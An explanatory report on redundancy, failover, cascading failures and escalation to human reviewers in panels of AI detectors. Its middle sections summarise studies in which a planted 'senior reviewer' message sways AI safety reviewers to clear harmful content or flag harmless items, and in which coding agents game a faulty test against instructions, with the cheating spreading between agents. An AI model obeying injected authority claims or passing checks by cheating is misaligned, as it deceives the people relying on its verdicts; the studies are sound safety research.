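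For almost an hour, the pilots had to keep pulling on the stick to stay level. They switched off the air data unit for sensor 3, which changed nothing. After exchanging messages with technicians on the ground, they switched off unit 2, which put the aircraft into alternate law. This removed the faulty protection, and the autopilot worked again. Airbus then advised crews in this situation to switch off two of the three units, and the European regulator made the procedure mandatory. A degraded mode can therefore be safer than a normal mode that runs on bad data, and operators need a way to enter it themselves.

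A rule published by the US Department of Transportation requires flight computers that are better at detecting blocked sensors, even when several are blocked at once.

### When the replacement is another language model

Companies that use language models over the internet often set up *failover*, which sends requests to a second model, perhaps from another provider, when the first doesn't respond. Unlike a spare copy of a database, which returns the same data as the original, a second language model accepts the same request but returns something different, according to tianpan.co.

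Engineers usually refine a prompt until it works with one model. A replacement model given the same prompt may add comments around its label that prevent the voter from parsing it, refuse requests that the original accepted, or use software tools differently. Switching in the middle of a long task is harder because the new model has to process the earlier conversation and may contradict decisions the old one made.

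Failover can also remove diversity while a status page still shows every detector as working. Suppose detector C in the running example fails over to the model that already serves as detector A, and the two copies always give the same label. They outvote B whenever it disagrees, so the system always gives A's answer. It misses 100 threats instead of 28 and produces 49,950 false alarms instead of 7,240. If one miss counts as much as 500 false alarms, this is slightly worse than dropping C and requiring A and B to agree.

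A replacement model is therefore a degraded mode and needs its own tests, task by task, before anyone relies on it. tianpan.co recommends repeating these tests on a schedule, and lists alternatives for tasks where the replacement isn't good enough:

- Reuse stored answers to common questions, with limits on their age.
- Return to the older program that the language model replaced.
- Put work that can wait in a queue.
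- Tell users that the feature is unavailable and show them how to do the task without it.

For tasks that affect money, health or legal rights, the post suggests that switching the feature off is probably the right degraded mode. A screening system can't switch off without letting everything through, so it needs to fall back on a queue or an older set of rules.

Backup providers don't help when something they all depend on fails. In November 2025 a configuration bug at Cloudflare, which carries and protects web traffic, made ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity unavailable at the same time for about three hours. A company using one of these services as the backup for another would have lost both. A small model on the company's own computers might have done worse work, but it would have kept running if it didn't depend on Cloudflare.

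### Testing a model before readmission

A model may still be faulty after it starts responding again. To check, the system can send it live events and record its labels without counting them as votes. Operators can then compare these labels with the other detectors' labels and also test the model on cases with known answers.

Suppose a detector must flag at least 85 of 100 known threats before it can vote again. A healthy detector with a 90% detection rate passes about 96% of the time, and one whose rate has dropped to 75% passes about 1% of the time. The test also needs known harmless events, because a detector that labels every event a threat would score 100 out of 100.

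A system should usually require more evidence to readmit a model than to exclude it. The solar telescope's software described earlier leaves its normal mode after three failed calls in a row and returns after one successful call. That is reasonable if the network is either up or down. But if half of all calls failed at random, the software would keep switching, leaving normal mode after 14 calls on average and returning about two calls later.

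A failed component can also pass a test because the conditions have changed. In the 2014 incident, the sensors froze at an outside temperature of −35°C. Specialists later examined all three and found no contamination, damage or defect that would explain the blockage. For a detector, replaying the events that came in when it failed, as well as running the standard test set, can guard against this problem.

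### Fault injection and rehearsals

Causing failures on purpose, which engineers call *fault injection*, gives the best evidence that a fallback works. For a panel of detectors, a tester can cut the connection to one of them, delay its answers past the time limit, replace all its labels with "harmless", or change some of its correct flags. The tester then measures how long the system takes to detect the fault, whether it excludes the right detector, and which voting rule it uses afterwards. If the million events in the running example arrive over one day, a detector stuck on "harmless" causes about seven extra misses for every hour the fault goes undetected.

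Tests should include the same fault in two detectors at once, because a design that handles one faulty detector may respond wrongly to two. If two of three detectors get stuck on "harmless", the majority rule never raises an alarm. A monitor that excludes whichever detector disagrees most would then remove the only working one, much as the A321's computers did.

Rehearsals can also reveal what is missing from the system around the models. A post on tianpan.co suggests blocking the main provider's address in a test environment for a couple of hours. It predicts that teams will usually find that requests switch over correctly, but that nobody has built a way to turn off less important features, so the full traffic overloads the replacement. The post also argues, based on one writer's impression rather than a survey, that companies rehearse failover for their most important systems once or twice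 a year but almost never for language models.

A few successful rehearsals are weak evidence that a failover is reliable. If it works 20 times out of 20, its true failure rate could be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Automated tests measure reliability better because they can run hundreds of times. Occasional rehearsals with the real staff show whether people know what to do.

Test conditions can also differ from real ones. David and Sartorius found that manufacturers could test sensors for watertightness in a different installation from the one on the aircraft. They called this a "safety loophole", though they didn't think it contributed to the Perpignan accident.

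The crew of the Perpignan flight tested a safety function. In its manual, Airbus told crews to perform the check no lower than about 10,000 feet, to expect that the protection might not work, and to decide beforehand how they would stop. The crew improvised the check at about 4,000 feet. Teams that rehearse failures in a live AI system need to take the same precautions by practising on a copy first, then on a small share of real traffic, and by agreeing in advance on what will end the test.

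## How does one failure spread, and what contains it?

A failure spreads when other components depend on the one that failed. In a system of several models, this can happen in four ways:

- One model gives a wrong output, and the next model uses it as input.
- Voters influence each other, or all read the same misleading message.
- A component stops, and its work overloads the ones that remain.
- Several components rely on one service, such as a cloud provider, and that service fails.

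Engineers call such a chain of failures a *cascade*. Models that never communicate can also make the same mistakes, but a cascade requires a connection. A designer can therefore contain it by cutting or limiting that connection, which usually means giving up some information or paying for idle capacity.

### Errors passed down a chain

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) planted errors in a chain of four AI agents that write financial reports. The first agent extracts figures from company filings, the second calculates changes and ratios, the third writes the report and the fourth reviews it. Only the first agent sees the filings.

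In one illustration, an agent gives Boeing's cost of sales as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The next agent uses the wrong figure to calculate an 8.3% increase, the writer agent attributes the increase to supply-chain disruption, and the reviewer agent approves the report because it is internally consistent.

Singh and Pawar altered 346 figures and asked GPT-4o to look for suspicious claims after each stage. It caught 72% of the errors in the extracted figures but only 51% in the finished reports.

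Checks between stages can stop an error before other agents build on it. Without checks, 61% of the errors survived to the final report. A program that compared the figures with reference data after each handoff cut this to 16%, while the same program used only at the end left 58%. The check right after extraction caught 75% of the errors, and all three checks together caught 77%. If a system can include only one check, it is therefore most useful right after extraction.

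These results probably exaggerate how much the timing matters, because the end check could detect errors but could not correct them or send the report back. In a separate test, a similar program still detected 67% of the errors in the finished reports. The checks also had the correct figures to compare against, which many real systems lack.

Checking between stages made the reports somewhat worse to read. Their quality was rated 3.93 out of 5, compared with 4.44 for reports checked at the end. In about a third of the cases the checks caught, the next agent removed the incorrect figure without inserting the correct one.

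A panel of detectors has a similar weakness if one model prepares the input for all of them. Suppose a model summarises each event for the three detectors in the running example, and its summaries omit the decisive detail for 40 of the 1,000 threats. All three detectors then miss those 40, and the majority rule misses 67 threats instead of 28. To prevent this, each detector could read the original event, which takes more computing, or its own summary from a separate model, which triples the number of summaries. An omission in one summary would then affect only one vote.

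### Six reviewers and one wrong message

In *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, Hu and Qu (2026) tested what happens when every panel member reads the same misleading message before voting. Six open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters each, judged content from six collections of harmless and harmful examples.

Each model first labelled an item as safe or unsafe on its own. It then saw a message with one line from each of six invented peers and labelled the item again. In the main test, all six peers gave the wrong label, and in the comparison, all six abstained. The panel flagged an item if at least four of the six models called it unsafe. The table shows the false-alarm rates.

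| What the reviewers saw | Average reviewer | Majority | Majority, if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The item alone | 36.4% | 21.6% | 8.6% |
| Six silent peers | 56.5% | 43.0% | 43.9% |
| Six wrong peers | 87.5% | 100% | 100% |

Voting reduced false alarms when peers were silent, but when peers were wrong, the panel flagged every harmless item, including a question about how to gut a fish.

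The vote amplified the error because the wrong message had changed most of the votes before the system counted them. If six reviewers err independently and at the same rate, a four-vote rule gives fewer false alarms than a single reviewer when each flags less than about 65% of harmless items, and more above that level. The message raised the average share of harmless items that a reviewer flagged from 56.5% to 87.5%.

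On the three collections for which Hu and Qu report each model's response, five of the six reviewers ended up flagging almost everything. Only the largest, Qwen2.5-32B, mostly resisted, but at least three would have had to resist to prevent a false alarm.

Reviewers were far more easily swayed towards "unsafe" than towards "safe". When the message contradicted the label a reviewer had given while its peers were silent, the reviewer switched 75.3% of the time if the message favoured "unsafe" and 16.8% of the time if it favoured "safe". The panel's miss rate on harmful content therefore rose only from 6.3% to 7.7%.

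Part of this difference comes from two models, gemma-2-9B and OLMo-2-7B, which called almost everything unsafe even with silent peers and never switched back. Without them, the rates are about 75% and 30%. Hu and Qu did not establish what causes the remaining gap. One possible reason is that developers train these models to be cautious about doubtful content, and a warning reinforces that caution.

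A message that appears to come from an authority can make AI reviewers miss threats. When a single "senior reviewer" declared harmful content safe, Qwen2.5-7B changed 99% of its correct labels and Llama-3.1-8B changed 76%, although two other models never changed theirs. An attacker who can insert text into the detectors' shared input may therefore have more success imitating an authority than a crowd.

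The experiment is close to a worst case because the peers were scripted and unanimous, whereas real panel members would often disagree or be right. The silent peers also differed from the wrong ones in their names and wording, so the comparison measures the effect of the whole message, not just the label.

Most of the models were small, and larger or newer ones may respond differently. In a brief test of four OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo switched to "unsafe" on every harmless item it had first judged safe. GPT-4.1 mini switched on 8% to 20% of items, depending on the collection, and the newer GPT-5.4 mini on 12% to 58%. A company can't assume that a newer model will resist switching, so it should test its panel with the kind of shared text the panel will receive in use. Telling the models to think independently is not enough, since this restored only 44% of the changed labels in Qwen2.5-7B.

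### When the second reader knows the first verdict

Earlier verdicts also influence people, though the effect in breast-cancer screening is much smaller. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) analysed the mammograms of 1.12 million women at 43 English centres. Some centres hid the first reader's decision from the second reader and others showed it.

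When the first reader recalled a woman attending her first screening, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see the decision and 69.8% if they could not. When the first reader had not recalled her, seeing the decision made no difference. The AI reviewers were also influenced mainly towards raising an alarm.

The difference of five percentage points matters because cases on which both readers agree usually skip arbitration. The share of recalled women who had cancer was slightly higher when decisions were hidden (22.1%) than when they were visible (20.6%). The number of cancers found did not clearly differ. Some of the difference may come from the centres, because they weren't assigned at random and first readers also recalled fewer women when the second reader was blinded, which copying can't explain.

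Cooper and colleagues also cite a Dutch programme that recalled every woman flagged by either reader. There, hiding the first reader's verdict from the second raised the share of cancers found from 76% to 83%, but also raised false-positive referrals from 2.2% to 2.6% of examinations.

Hiding the first reader's decision is easy, since the English software just displays "Entered" in its place, but it gives arbitrators more work. When the first reader recalled a woman, the second disagreed in 39% of cases if the decision was hidden, compared with 33% if it was visible.

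### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that share their work can copy forbidden methods as well as wrong labels. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which correct code always failed one faulty test. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

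Vaid found that 7% of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then placed agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's code. A program labelled code "accepted" if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater and no labels, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds.

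Rejecting a cheat did not always stop it from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them in the record also cheated. One likely reason is that the record still showed code that passed the faulty test, which no honest solution could pass.

*Quarantine* would go further by removing the rejected work from the shared record. Vaid proposes this as a question for future research, so there is no evidence yet on how well it works. Removing the work would prevent other agents from learning which approaches to avoid, and investigators would need their own copy of it.

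Warnings worked much better before the system had accepted the cheat. After a teammate posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the code had no label, compared with 82% when the record already listed it as accepted. Checks should therefore run before a result enters a shared record.

Replacing an agent that has seen a cheat may also help. When agents moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the rate was 39%. But the fresh agent lacks any useful context the notes leave out.

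Most of the 17 experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and began with a planted cheat. All used programming problems with a faulty test. Models also differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat.

### Should models discuss a case before they vote?

The main argument for discussion among agents is that it gives a correct minority a chance to persuade a wrong majority. In the *Minority Sentinel* (2026) experiments, majority voting was 74.3% accurate, while a system that always picked a correct agent when there was one would have reached 84.3%. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) concludes that discussion works when agents are willing to overturn a wrong consensus, but that weaker models tend to defer to the majority.

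However, most of the measured benefit comes from the vote. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) had five copies of a small Qwen model answer seven sets of questions. A single copy averaged 72.1%, a majority vote without discussion 76.9%, and the best form of discussion 73.8%.

Choi and colleagues explain this with a simple model. Each agent places some weight on each possible answer, picks one at random in proportion to those weights, and then adds weight to every answer it hears. Discussion makes the agents more alike, but it doesn't make them more accurate on average. If all agents start out giving the correct answer 60% of the time, about 60% of the answers each one hears will be correct, so the expected share of its weight on the correct answer stays at 60%.

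The model doesn't account for good arguments being more persuasive than bad ones. When Choi and colleagues changed the procedure so that correct answers had more influence, discussion did improve the results. Applying that change in practice requires a way to recognise which answers are likely to be correct.

*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) measured how discussion affects independence by comparing three copies of a model that discussed their answers with three that reconsidered alone. Discussion raised accuracy over the first vote by about one percentage point for two models and had no clear benefit for a third. But unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 points more common after discussion than when the copies reconsidered alone.

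Three copies of a model that debated for twelve rounds were worth only 1.02 to 1.07 effective votes on questions where they had initially disagreed, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 without discussion. By then, 94% to 99% of these groups were unanimous. A system that refers cases to a person when the copies disagree would therefore refer almost none of these. The models had only 8 to 10 billion parameters, and panels of different models might stay more independent.

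Discussion between models seems least useful for yes-or-no decisions. In *SLMJury* (2026), small models judged whether answers were correct, and no group that discussed its verdicts beat its strongest member working alone. A yes-or-no verdict gives the other models little to examine, so a confident but wrong verdict can spread. *SLMJury* notes that discussion can help with open-ended tasks.

A screening system should therefore record every detector's vote before any detector sees another's. If it allows discussion, it should do so only for split votes and still use the original votes to decide which cases need a person. In the running example, the detectors disagree on about 14% of events, so discussing only split votes would still add calls for roughly 143,000 events.

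### Load that moves to the survivors

Suppose three servers run copies of the same detector, each at 70% of its capacity. If one stops, its work pushes the other two to 105% each. They slow down, requests time out, and the programs that sent them try again. If each program retries three times and every attempt fails, the number of requests quadruples.

ChatGPT had a failure of this kind on 4 February 2026, according to OpenAI (2026). A cloud provider took one copy of a database offline for routine maintenance. Its traffic moved to the remaining copies, and automatic retries added more. Users saw elevated error rates for 53 minutes, peaking at about 18%.

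Three measures limit this kind of cascade:

- *Reserved capacity* lets the remaining servers absorb the extra work. Three servers can cover the loss of one if each normally runs at no more than two thirds of its capacity, so the company pays for 50% more capacity than its traffic needs.
- *Capped retries* limit the extra traffic that failures create. For example, a program could retry once after a random delay, and stop retrying altogether if retries exceed 10% of its normal traffic. Some requests will then fail that another attempt would have saved.
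- A *circuit breaker* stops calls to a failing component. It might block all calls for 30 seconds after five failures in a row, then let one test call through. This gives the component time to recover and lets the voter enter a degraded mode without waiting for more timeouts. But the system loses that component's vote on every event in the meantime, including events it could have handled.

Reserved capacity can also disappear unnoticed. OpenAI reported that six days after the database incident, one group of ChatGPT's model servers couldn't keep up with demand because an earlier reallocation had left less spare capacity than expected. Engineers restored service partly by *load shedding*, or rejecting some requests so that the rest succeed.

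A circuit breaker that counts only missing answers and error messages won't react to wrong answers. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, describes such a case in its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025). AWS had designed its customer support site to bypass an account-checking system if that system failed. During an outage in October 2025, the system returned invalid answers instead, and the site locked out legitimate users.

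Overload can also outlast the fault that caused it. In the same outage, the software that manages AWS's physical servers lost contact with many of them. After the original fault was fixed, the software had so many connections to restore that attempts timed out before they finished, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. Engineers had to limit incoming work and restart machines, and restoring all the connections took about three hours.

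### Dependencies that nobody counted

The AWS outage began when a conflict between two redundant programs left a database service without a network address. Three of these programs ran in separate locations to keep the address up to date and the service available. One ran late and replaced a new record with an old one, and another then deleted the old record. Many other AWS services needed the database and failed with it.

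The Cloudflare outage mentioned earlier started with the input file of a single model, which scores web traffic to identify bots. Cloudflare (2025) explains that a database change doubled the file's size, exceeding the limit its traffic software could handle. The newer version of that software failed and returned error pages. The older version kept running but gave all traffic a score of zero, so customers who blocked bots also blocked real visitors. Websites could have worked without the bot scores, but the oversized file still took many of them offline.

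Separate AI providers can have outages at the same time. eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* reports that outages of ChatGPT, Claude and Grok overlapped for more than an hour in September 2026. Overlap alone doesn't establish the cause. In its coverage of simultaneous AI outages, the Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi found no verified evidence that users switching from Claude had brought down ChatGPT. A company that wants independent detectors needs to list what each one depends on, including its cloud region, login service and network provider, and include these dependencies in its fault-injection tests.

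After its outage, Cloudflare began sending most configuration changes to a small share of traffic first and reversing them automatically if errors rise. If its software can't read a new file for the bot model, it keeps using the last one that worked or, if there is none, lets traffic through without the bot check. Cloudflare updates this file every few minutes to keep up with new attacks, so an old file may miss the latest bots, and running without a file leaves no protection from bots.

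Automatic protection can spread a failure. During the AWS outage, health checks tested new servers before their network connections were ready, so working equipment failed the checks and was removed from service. Some applications then had too little capacity, and engineers had to turn off the automatic removal. In July 2026, OpenAI had a second wave of errors while recovering from a network failure, because its infrastructure provider's defences against traffic floods began to drop traffic (OpenAI, 2026).

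In response, AWS planned to limit how much capacity these health checks can remove. A similar limit for a panel of three detectors could let a monitor exclude one detector automatically but require a person's approval to exclude a second.

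## When should a case go to a human operator?

A case should go to a person if the review is likely to prevent enough harm to justify the time and resources it takes, and if someone is free to do it in time. Several signs can trigger a review, but most fail when all the models confidently make the same mistake. The number of reviewers also limits which voting rules a system can use.

### Five triggers

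| Trigger | What it can catch | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence of one model | Borderline cases | Misses confident errors |
| Disagreement between models | Errors that only some models make | Misses errors they all make |
| Unfamiliar input | New kinds of threat, even if every model clears them | Most unfamiliar events are harmless |
| High stakes | Errors just before an irreversible action | Sends people many easy cases |
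| Loss of a component | Cases that a reduced panel can't decide reliably | Can send thousands of cases at once |

Low confidence requires the fewest resources of any trigger because it needs only one model. A common way to measure a language model's confidence is to ask it the same question many times and count how many answers agree. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) asked small Qwen models each question 20 times. On mathematics problems, answers with more agreement were more often correct. On a set of medical questions, agreement was a very weak indicator of correctness. Even when all 20 answers matched, two of the models were right only 79% and 68% of the time. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) reports a similar problem on hard science questions, where repeated answers largely agreed in 77% of entries and 48% of those were wrong.

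A second model can expose some of these confident errors. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measures the probability that a second model assigns to the first model's answer, so that a system can send the least probable answers to a person. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) treats disagreement as strong evidence that a case is worth reviewing, but agreement as only weak evidence that the answer is right. In one case it describes, developers were trying out a cheaper model, and its different result led them to discover a wrong translation that their system had already accepted.

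Models also tend to disagree on cases that divide people. In the more reliable datasets of *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), average agreement between 13 models and a human coder fell from about 0.89 on clear texts to 0.66 on ambiguous ones. Reviewers therefore get many cases with no obvious answer and may need information the models didn't have.

High stakes can justify human review even when the models agree. In the running example, three votes are not enough evidence to erase a file when 1 event in 1,000 is a threat. Checking all 854 events with three votes before erasing any files would take operators about 43 hours, at three minutes per event.

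Losing a component can leave reviewers with more cases than they can handle. With three working detectors, 7,361 events per million get exactly two votes. If one detector fails and the system escalates every disagreement between the other two, people receive about 95,100 events. They could instead review only the 3,308 events that both detectors flag, but the system would then miss 190 threats. Designers therefore have to specify which cases go to people in a degraded mode, as well as which votes count.

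### Abstaining and deferring

In *selective prediction*, a model answers only if its confidence is above a threshold, and otherwise abstains, like the voting panels described earlier.

*Learning to defer* adds an estimate of whether a person would do better. Suppose a model is 70% likely to be right about both a suspicious invoice and a strange network packet, while a reviewer would be right about 95% of such invoices but only 60% of such packets. Selective prediction treats the two cases alike, but learning to defer sends only the invoice to the reviewer. However, it needs records of how people decided similar cases.

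The best confidence threshold depends on the costs. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, let c be the cost of a review and w the cost of a wrong decision. If the model is right with probability p, acting on its answer costs (1 − p)w on average. Escalating is therefore cheaper if

p < 1 − c/w.

If an error costs as much as four reviews, the system should send a case to a human operator whenever the model is less than 75% likely to be right. This threshold applies only if the operator always decides correctly.

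DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also let eight language models choose when to escalate, in tasks such as loan approval and content moderation. They gave each model an accuracy figure for similar cases but no costs. Two models mostly acted on their own answers once the accuracy exceeded about 55%. Four others mostly escalated at accuracies up to 90%, and two of these mostly escalated even above that. Model size did not predict the threshold. The models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the combinations of model and condition.

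When GPT-5-mini was given the costs and allowed more reasoning, its share of correct escalation decisions rose from 65% to 87%. A Qwen model trained to do the cost calculation was right almost every time when it had an accuracy figure, but only about 84% of the time without one. It therefore seems safer to set the threshold outside the model, using measured accuracy, than to rely on the model to decide when to escalate.

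### The guarantee in "Trust or Escalate"

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, show how to choose a confidence threshold with a statistical guarantee. Their models judge which of two responses people would prefer. The user sets a target, such as 90% agreement with people on the cases the models decide, and an acceptable risk of missing that target, such as 10%. The method then works as follows:

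1. Collect a calibration set of cases that people have labelled, typically 500.
2. Start with a very strict confidence threshold. Among the calibration cases that pass it, count how often the model disagrees with people.
3. Calculate how high the true disagreement rate could plausibly be, given that the count may be lucky.
4. Lower the threshold step by step, and stop before this upper limit exceeds 10%.
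5. Use the model's judgement on new cases that pass the threshold. Send the rest to a stronger model with its own threshold, and abstain if no model is confident enough.

The allowance for luck affects which thresholds the method accepts. If 200 calibration cases pass a threshold, the method accepts that threshold with 14 disagreements (7%) but rejects it with 15.

Jung and colleagues tested the method on summaries with these targets, using 1,000 random splits of the data. It reached 90% agreement in 90.8% of the splits, while accepting every GPT-4 judgement with a confidence of at least 90% did so in only 42%. The method judged 55.7% of the cases and abstained on the rest. A company would have to decide whether to send those to people.

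The guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same source as the calibration set, that disagreement with people tends to rise as the threshold falls, and that the human label is correct. When Jung and colleagues calibrated on responses from some chatbots and tested on responses from others, the method still reached its target more than 90% of the time. Attackers who deliberately change their methods would be a harder test.

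The guarantee covers the average over all the cases the models decide, so when threats are rare, a threat-screening system could meet the target by clearing everything. A company would need a separate guarantee for threats, and may have too few labelled threats to calibrate it.

### Act, ask or clear

The three detectors in the running example can use their vote count to sort events into three groups:

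| Votes for the alarm | What the system does | Events | Threats among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Blocks the event | 854 | 729 |
| 2 | Sends it to a person | about 7,360 | 243 |
| 0 or 1 | Clears it | about 991,800 | 28 |

This three-way rule wrongly clears the same 28 threats as the majority rule, but it reduces false alarms. If the reviewers make no mistakes, they release about 7,120 harmless events that the majority rule would have blocked.

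A more cautious system could escalate every split vote, including events with only one vote. Operators would then review about 142,600 cases, which at three minutes each would take about 7,130 hours instead of 370. The extra cases contain only 27 threats, so finding each one would take about 250 hours, compared with an hour and a half for each threat among the two-vote cases.

The costs also show when the three-way rule is best. A review is worthwhile if it costs less than the expected harm from the best automatic decision. Suppose a miss is as bad as 500 false alarms:

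- With three votes, the best automatic decision is to block, which is wrong 15% of the time. The expected harm is 0.15 false alarms.
- With two votes, it is also to block, which is wrong 97% of the time. The expected harm is 0.97 false alarms.
- With one vote, it is to clear. Only 0.02% of these events are threats, so the expected harm is 0.1 false alarms.

The three-way rule is therefore best if a review costs between 0.15 and 0.97 times as much as a false alarm. If a review costs less than that, checking more cases is justified, but only if the company has enough reviewers. With 500 hours of review per million events, it can review 10,000 cases, which covers all the two-vote events but only 7% of split votes. A designer should find out how many hours of review are available before choosing the voting rule.

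Large platforms have far more posts than human reviewers can check. Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in 2023, according to *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024). That is four million posts per reviewer each month. A reviewer who works 120 hours a month and spends three minutes on each post can check 0.06% of that number.

### What disagreement cannot catch

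If every model makes the same mistake, there is no disagreement to trigger a review. Kohli's nine judges, for instance, were unanimous and wrong on 29 items. Gorbett and colleagues give a formula for the share of the more accurate model's errors that a second model exposes by disagreeing:

1 − P(both wrong)/P(more accurate model wrong).

If two detectors each miss 10% of threats and their misses are independent, 1% of threats get past both, so disagreement between the detectors exposes 90% of either one's misses. With the shared blind spot of 40 threats, 4.4% get past both, and disagreement exposes only 56% of either one's misses.

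Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check for shared errors that needs no labels. A tester gives two models a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they share an error. The check misses the error if both accept only the false claim, because their answers are then consistent. The researchers also trained a classifier to find shared errors from the models' internal activations. It ranked a shared error above a correct agreement 82% of the time on familiar kinds of data, but only about 65% on new kinds.

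A check for unfamiliar input could find some of the 40 invisible threats. Suppose it flags half of them, along with 1% of harmless events. The table compares reviewing these flagged events with other uses of the reviewers' time in the blind-spot example.

| Cases people review | Cases per threat found | Hours per threat found |
|---|---|---|
| Events with two votes | 46 | 2.3 |
| Events flagged as unfamiliar | about 500 | 25 |
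| Events with one vote | about 12,800 | 640 |
| Random sample of events with no votes | about 21,300 | 1,070 |

In this example, extra hours are best spent on the two-vote events first and then on the unfamiliar ones. The check used here is invented, and a real one may perform worse.

Having operators review a random sample of cases is a poor way to catch threats, but it can reveal whether the system's accuracy estimates are wrong. Saketos and colleagues point out that a system that learns only from the cases it escalates gets no feedback on the answers it accepts. If it overestimates its accuracy on some kind of case, it may stop escalating those cases and never discover the mistake.

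### Why waiting times rise near full load

A reviewer who spends three minutes on each case can handle 20 an hour. If 16 arrive in an average hour, the reviewer has room for four more, so a burst of 20 extra cases takes five hours to clear. At 18 arrivals an hour, the same burst takes 10 hours, and at 19 it takes 20 hours.

Cases also arrive unevenly in normal operation. In the standard model of a single queue, with random arrivals and widely varying review times, the average wait before a review starts is

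review time × load/(1 − load),

where load is the share of the reviewer's capacity in use.

| Load | Average wait with three-minute reviews |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3 minutes |
| 80% | 12 minutes |
| 90% | 27 minutes |
| 95% | 57 minutes |
| 99% | about 5 hours |

The wait rises so steeply because reviewers can't use a quiet spell to work on cases that haven't arrived yet, and at high load they have little spare time to catch up after a busy one. Above 100% load, the backlog keeps growing until arrivals slow down or more reviewers start work.

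A large team handles random bursts better than a small one because a new case can go to whoever is free, but a long surge can still overwhelm it. If the million events in the example arrive evenly over a day, the three-way rule sends reviewers about 307 cases an hour. Twenty reviewers on duty can handle 400 an hour, so they work at 77% of capacity. If an attack campaign makes 1 event in 50 a threat, two-vote cases rise to about 493 an hour, and the backlog grows by 93 cases an hour.

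### When the queue is full

The system should escalate fewer cases as the queue grows, because each new case delays others. Saketos and colleagues prove that the best policy does this. In their main experiments, the penalty for a review is a quarter of the penalty for a wrong answer. If there were no penalty for waiting, the system should escalate any answer less than 75% likely to be right. With a waiting penalty, the threshold is at most about 69%, and it drops further as the queue grows.

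Lykouris and Weng criticise moderation systems that use fixed thresholds because borderline posts overload the reviewers during a surge, while in quiet periods the system makes mistakes that idle reviewers could have prevented. They propose instead comparing the harm that a review could prevent with the number of similar posts already waiting.

Reviewers should start with the cases where a review is likely to prevent the most harm. This depends on how likely the threat is, how much damage it could do and how soon. For example, a post that most people have already seen is less urgent than one that is just starting to spread.

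Low-ranked cases may never reach the front of the queue, so each case needs a deadline and a safe default if nobody reviews it by then. Attackers can exploit any default by flooding the queue. If the default lets events pass, a real attack can get through unreviewed, and if it holds them, legitimate users can't get their work done.

The system therefore also needs a way to slow the intake. It could limit uploads per account, ask senders for more proof of identity, or postpone scans that aren't urgent. Calling in more reviewers helps too, if the company has trained them beforehand.

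### The handover

Guidance from Microsoft lists several ways a handover to a person can go wrong. The signal may be unclear, go unnoticed or come too late, and the person may not know how to take over or what to do next. To avoid this, a handover should include:

- The original event, not just a model's summary of it.
- Each detector's vote and score, and the reason for the escalation.
- What the system has already done, and any actions it has left unfinished.
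- The deadline, and what happens if nobody decides in time.
- The actions the reviewer can take.

Someone also has to be responsible for a case while it waits. The system can reasonably keep control until a named person accepts the case, taking only reversible actions until then, such as holding a file. After that, the system shouldn't change the outcome without that person's approval. If nobody accepts the case by the deadline, it should go to a named deputy or follow the default.

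### What the EU AI Act requires

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee "high-risk" AI systems effectively while they are in use. These systems include some used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, override its output, and stop it in a safe state. The system's provider must also help them stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on automated output.

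Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in camera footage. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before the organisation acts on it. This unanimity rule should reduce wrongful identifications but cause the organisation to reject more correct ones. Recital 73, an explanatory passage that Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows the system's operator to be one of the two. The two-person rule doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

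Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. The European Commission's *Article 15* page states that providers may achieve robustness through redundancy, which may include "backup or fail-safe plans", so redundancy is not explicitly required. Providers of systems that keep learning in use must also limit feedback loops in which biased outputs affect later inputs. A detector that learns only from the cases it escalates could create such a loop.

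Neither article sets a maximum workload or response time for reviewers. A company could give them a stop button and still send them 20 times as many cases as they can read. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers compliance tests that range from simple checklists to experiments on how well oversight works. This arrangement might pass a checklist, but an experiment with a realistic workload would probably reveal the problem.

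As of December 2026, neither article applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to these dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act, which include remote biometric identification.
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that fall under the EU safety laws in Annex I.

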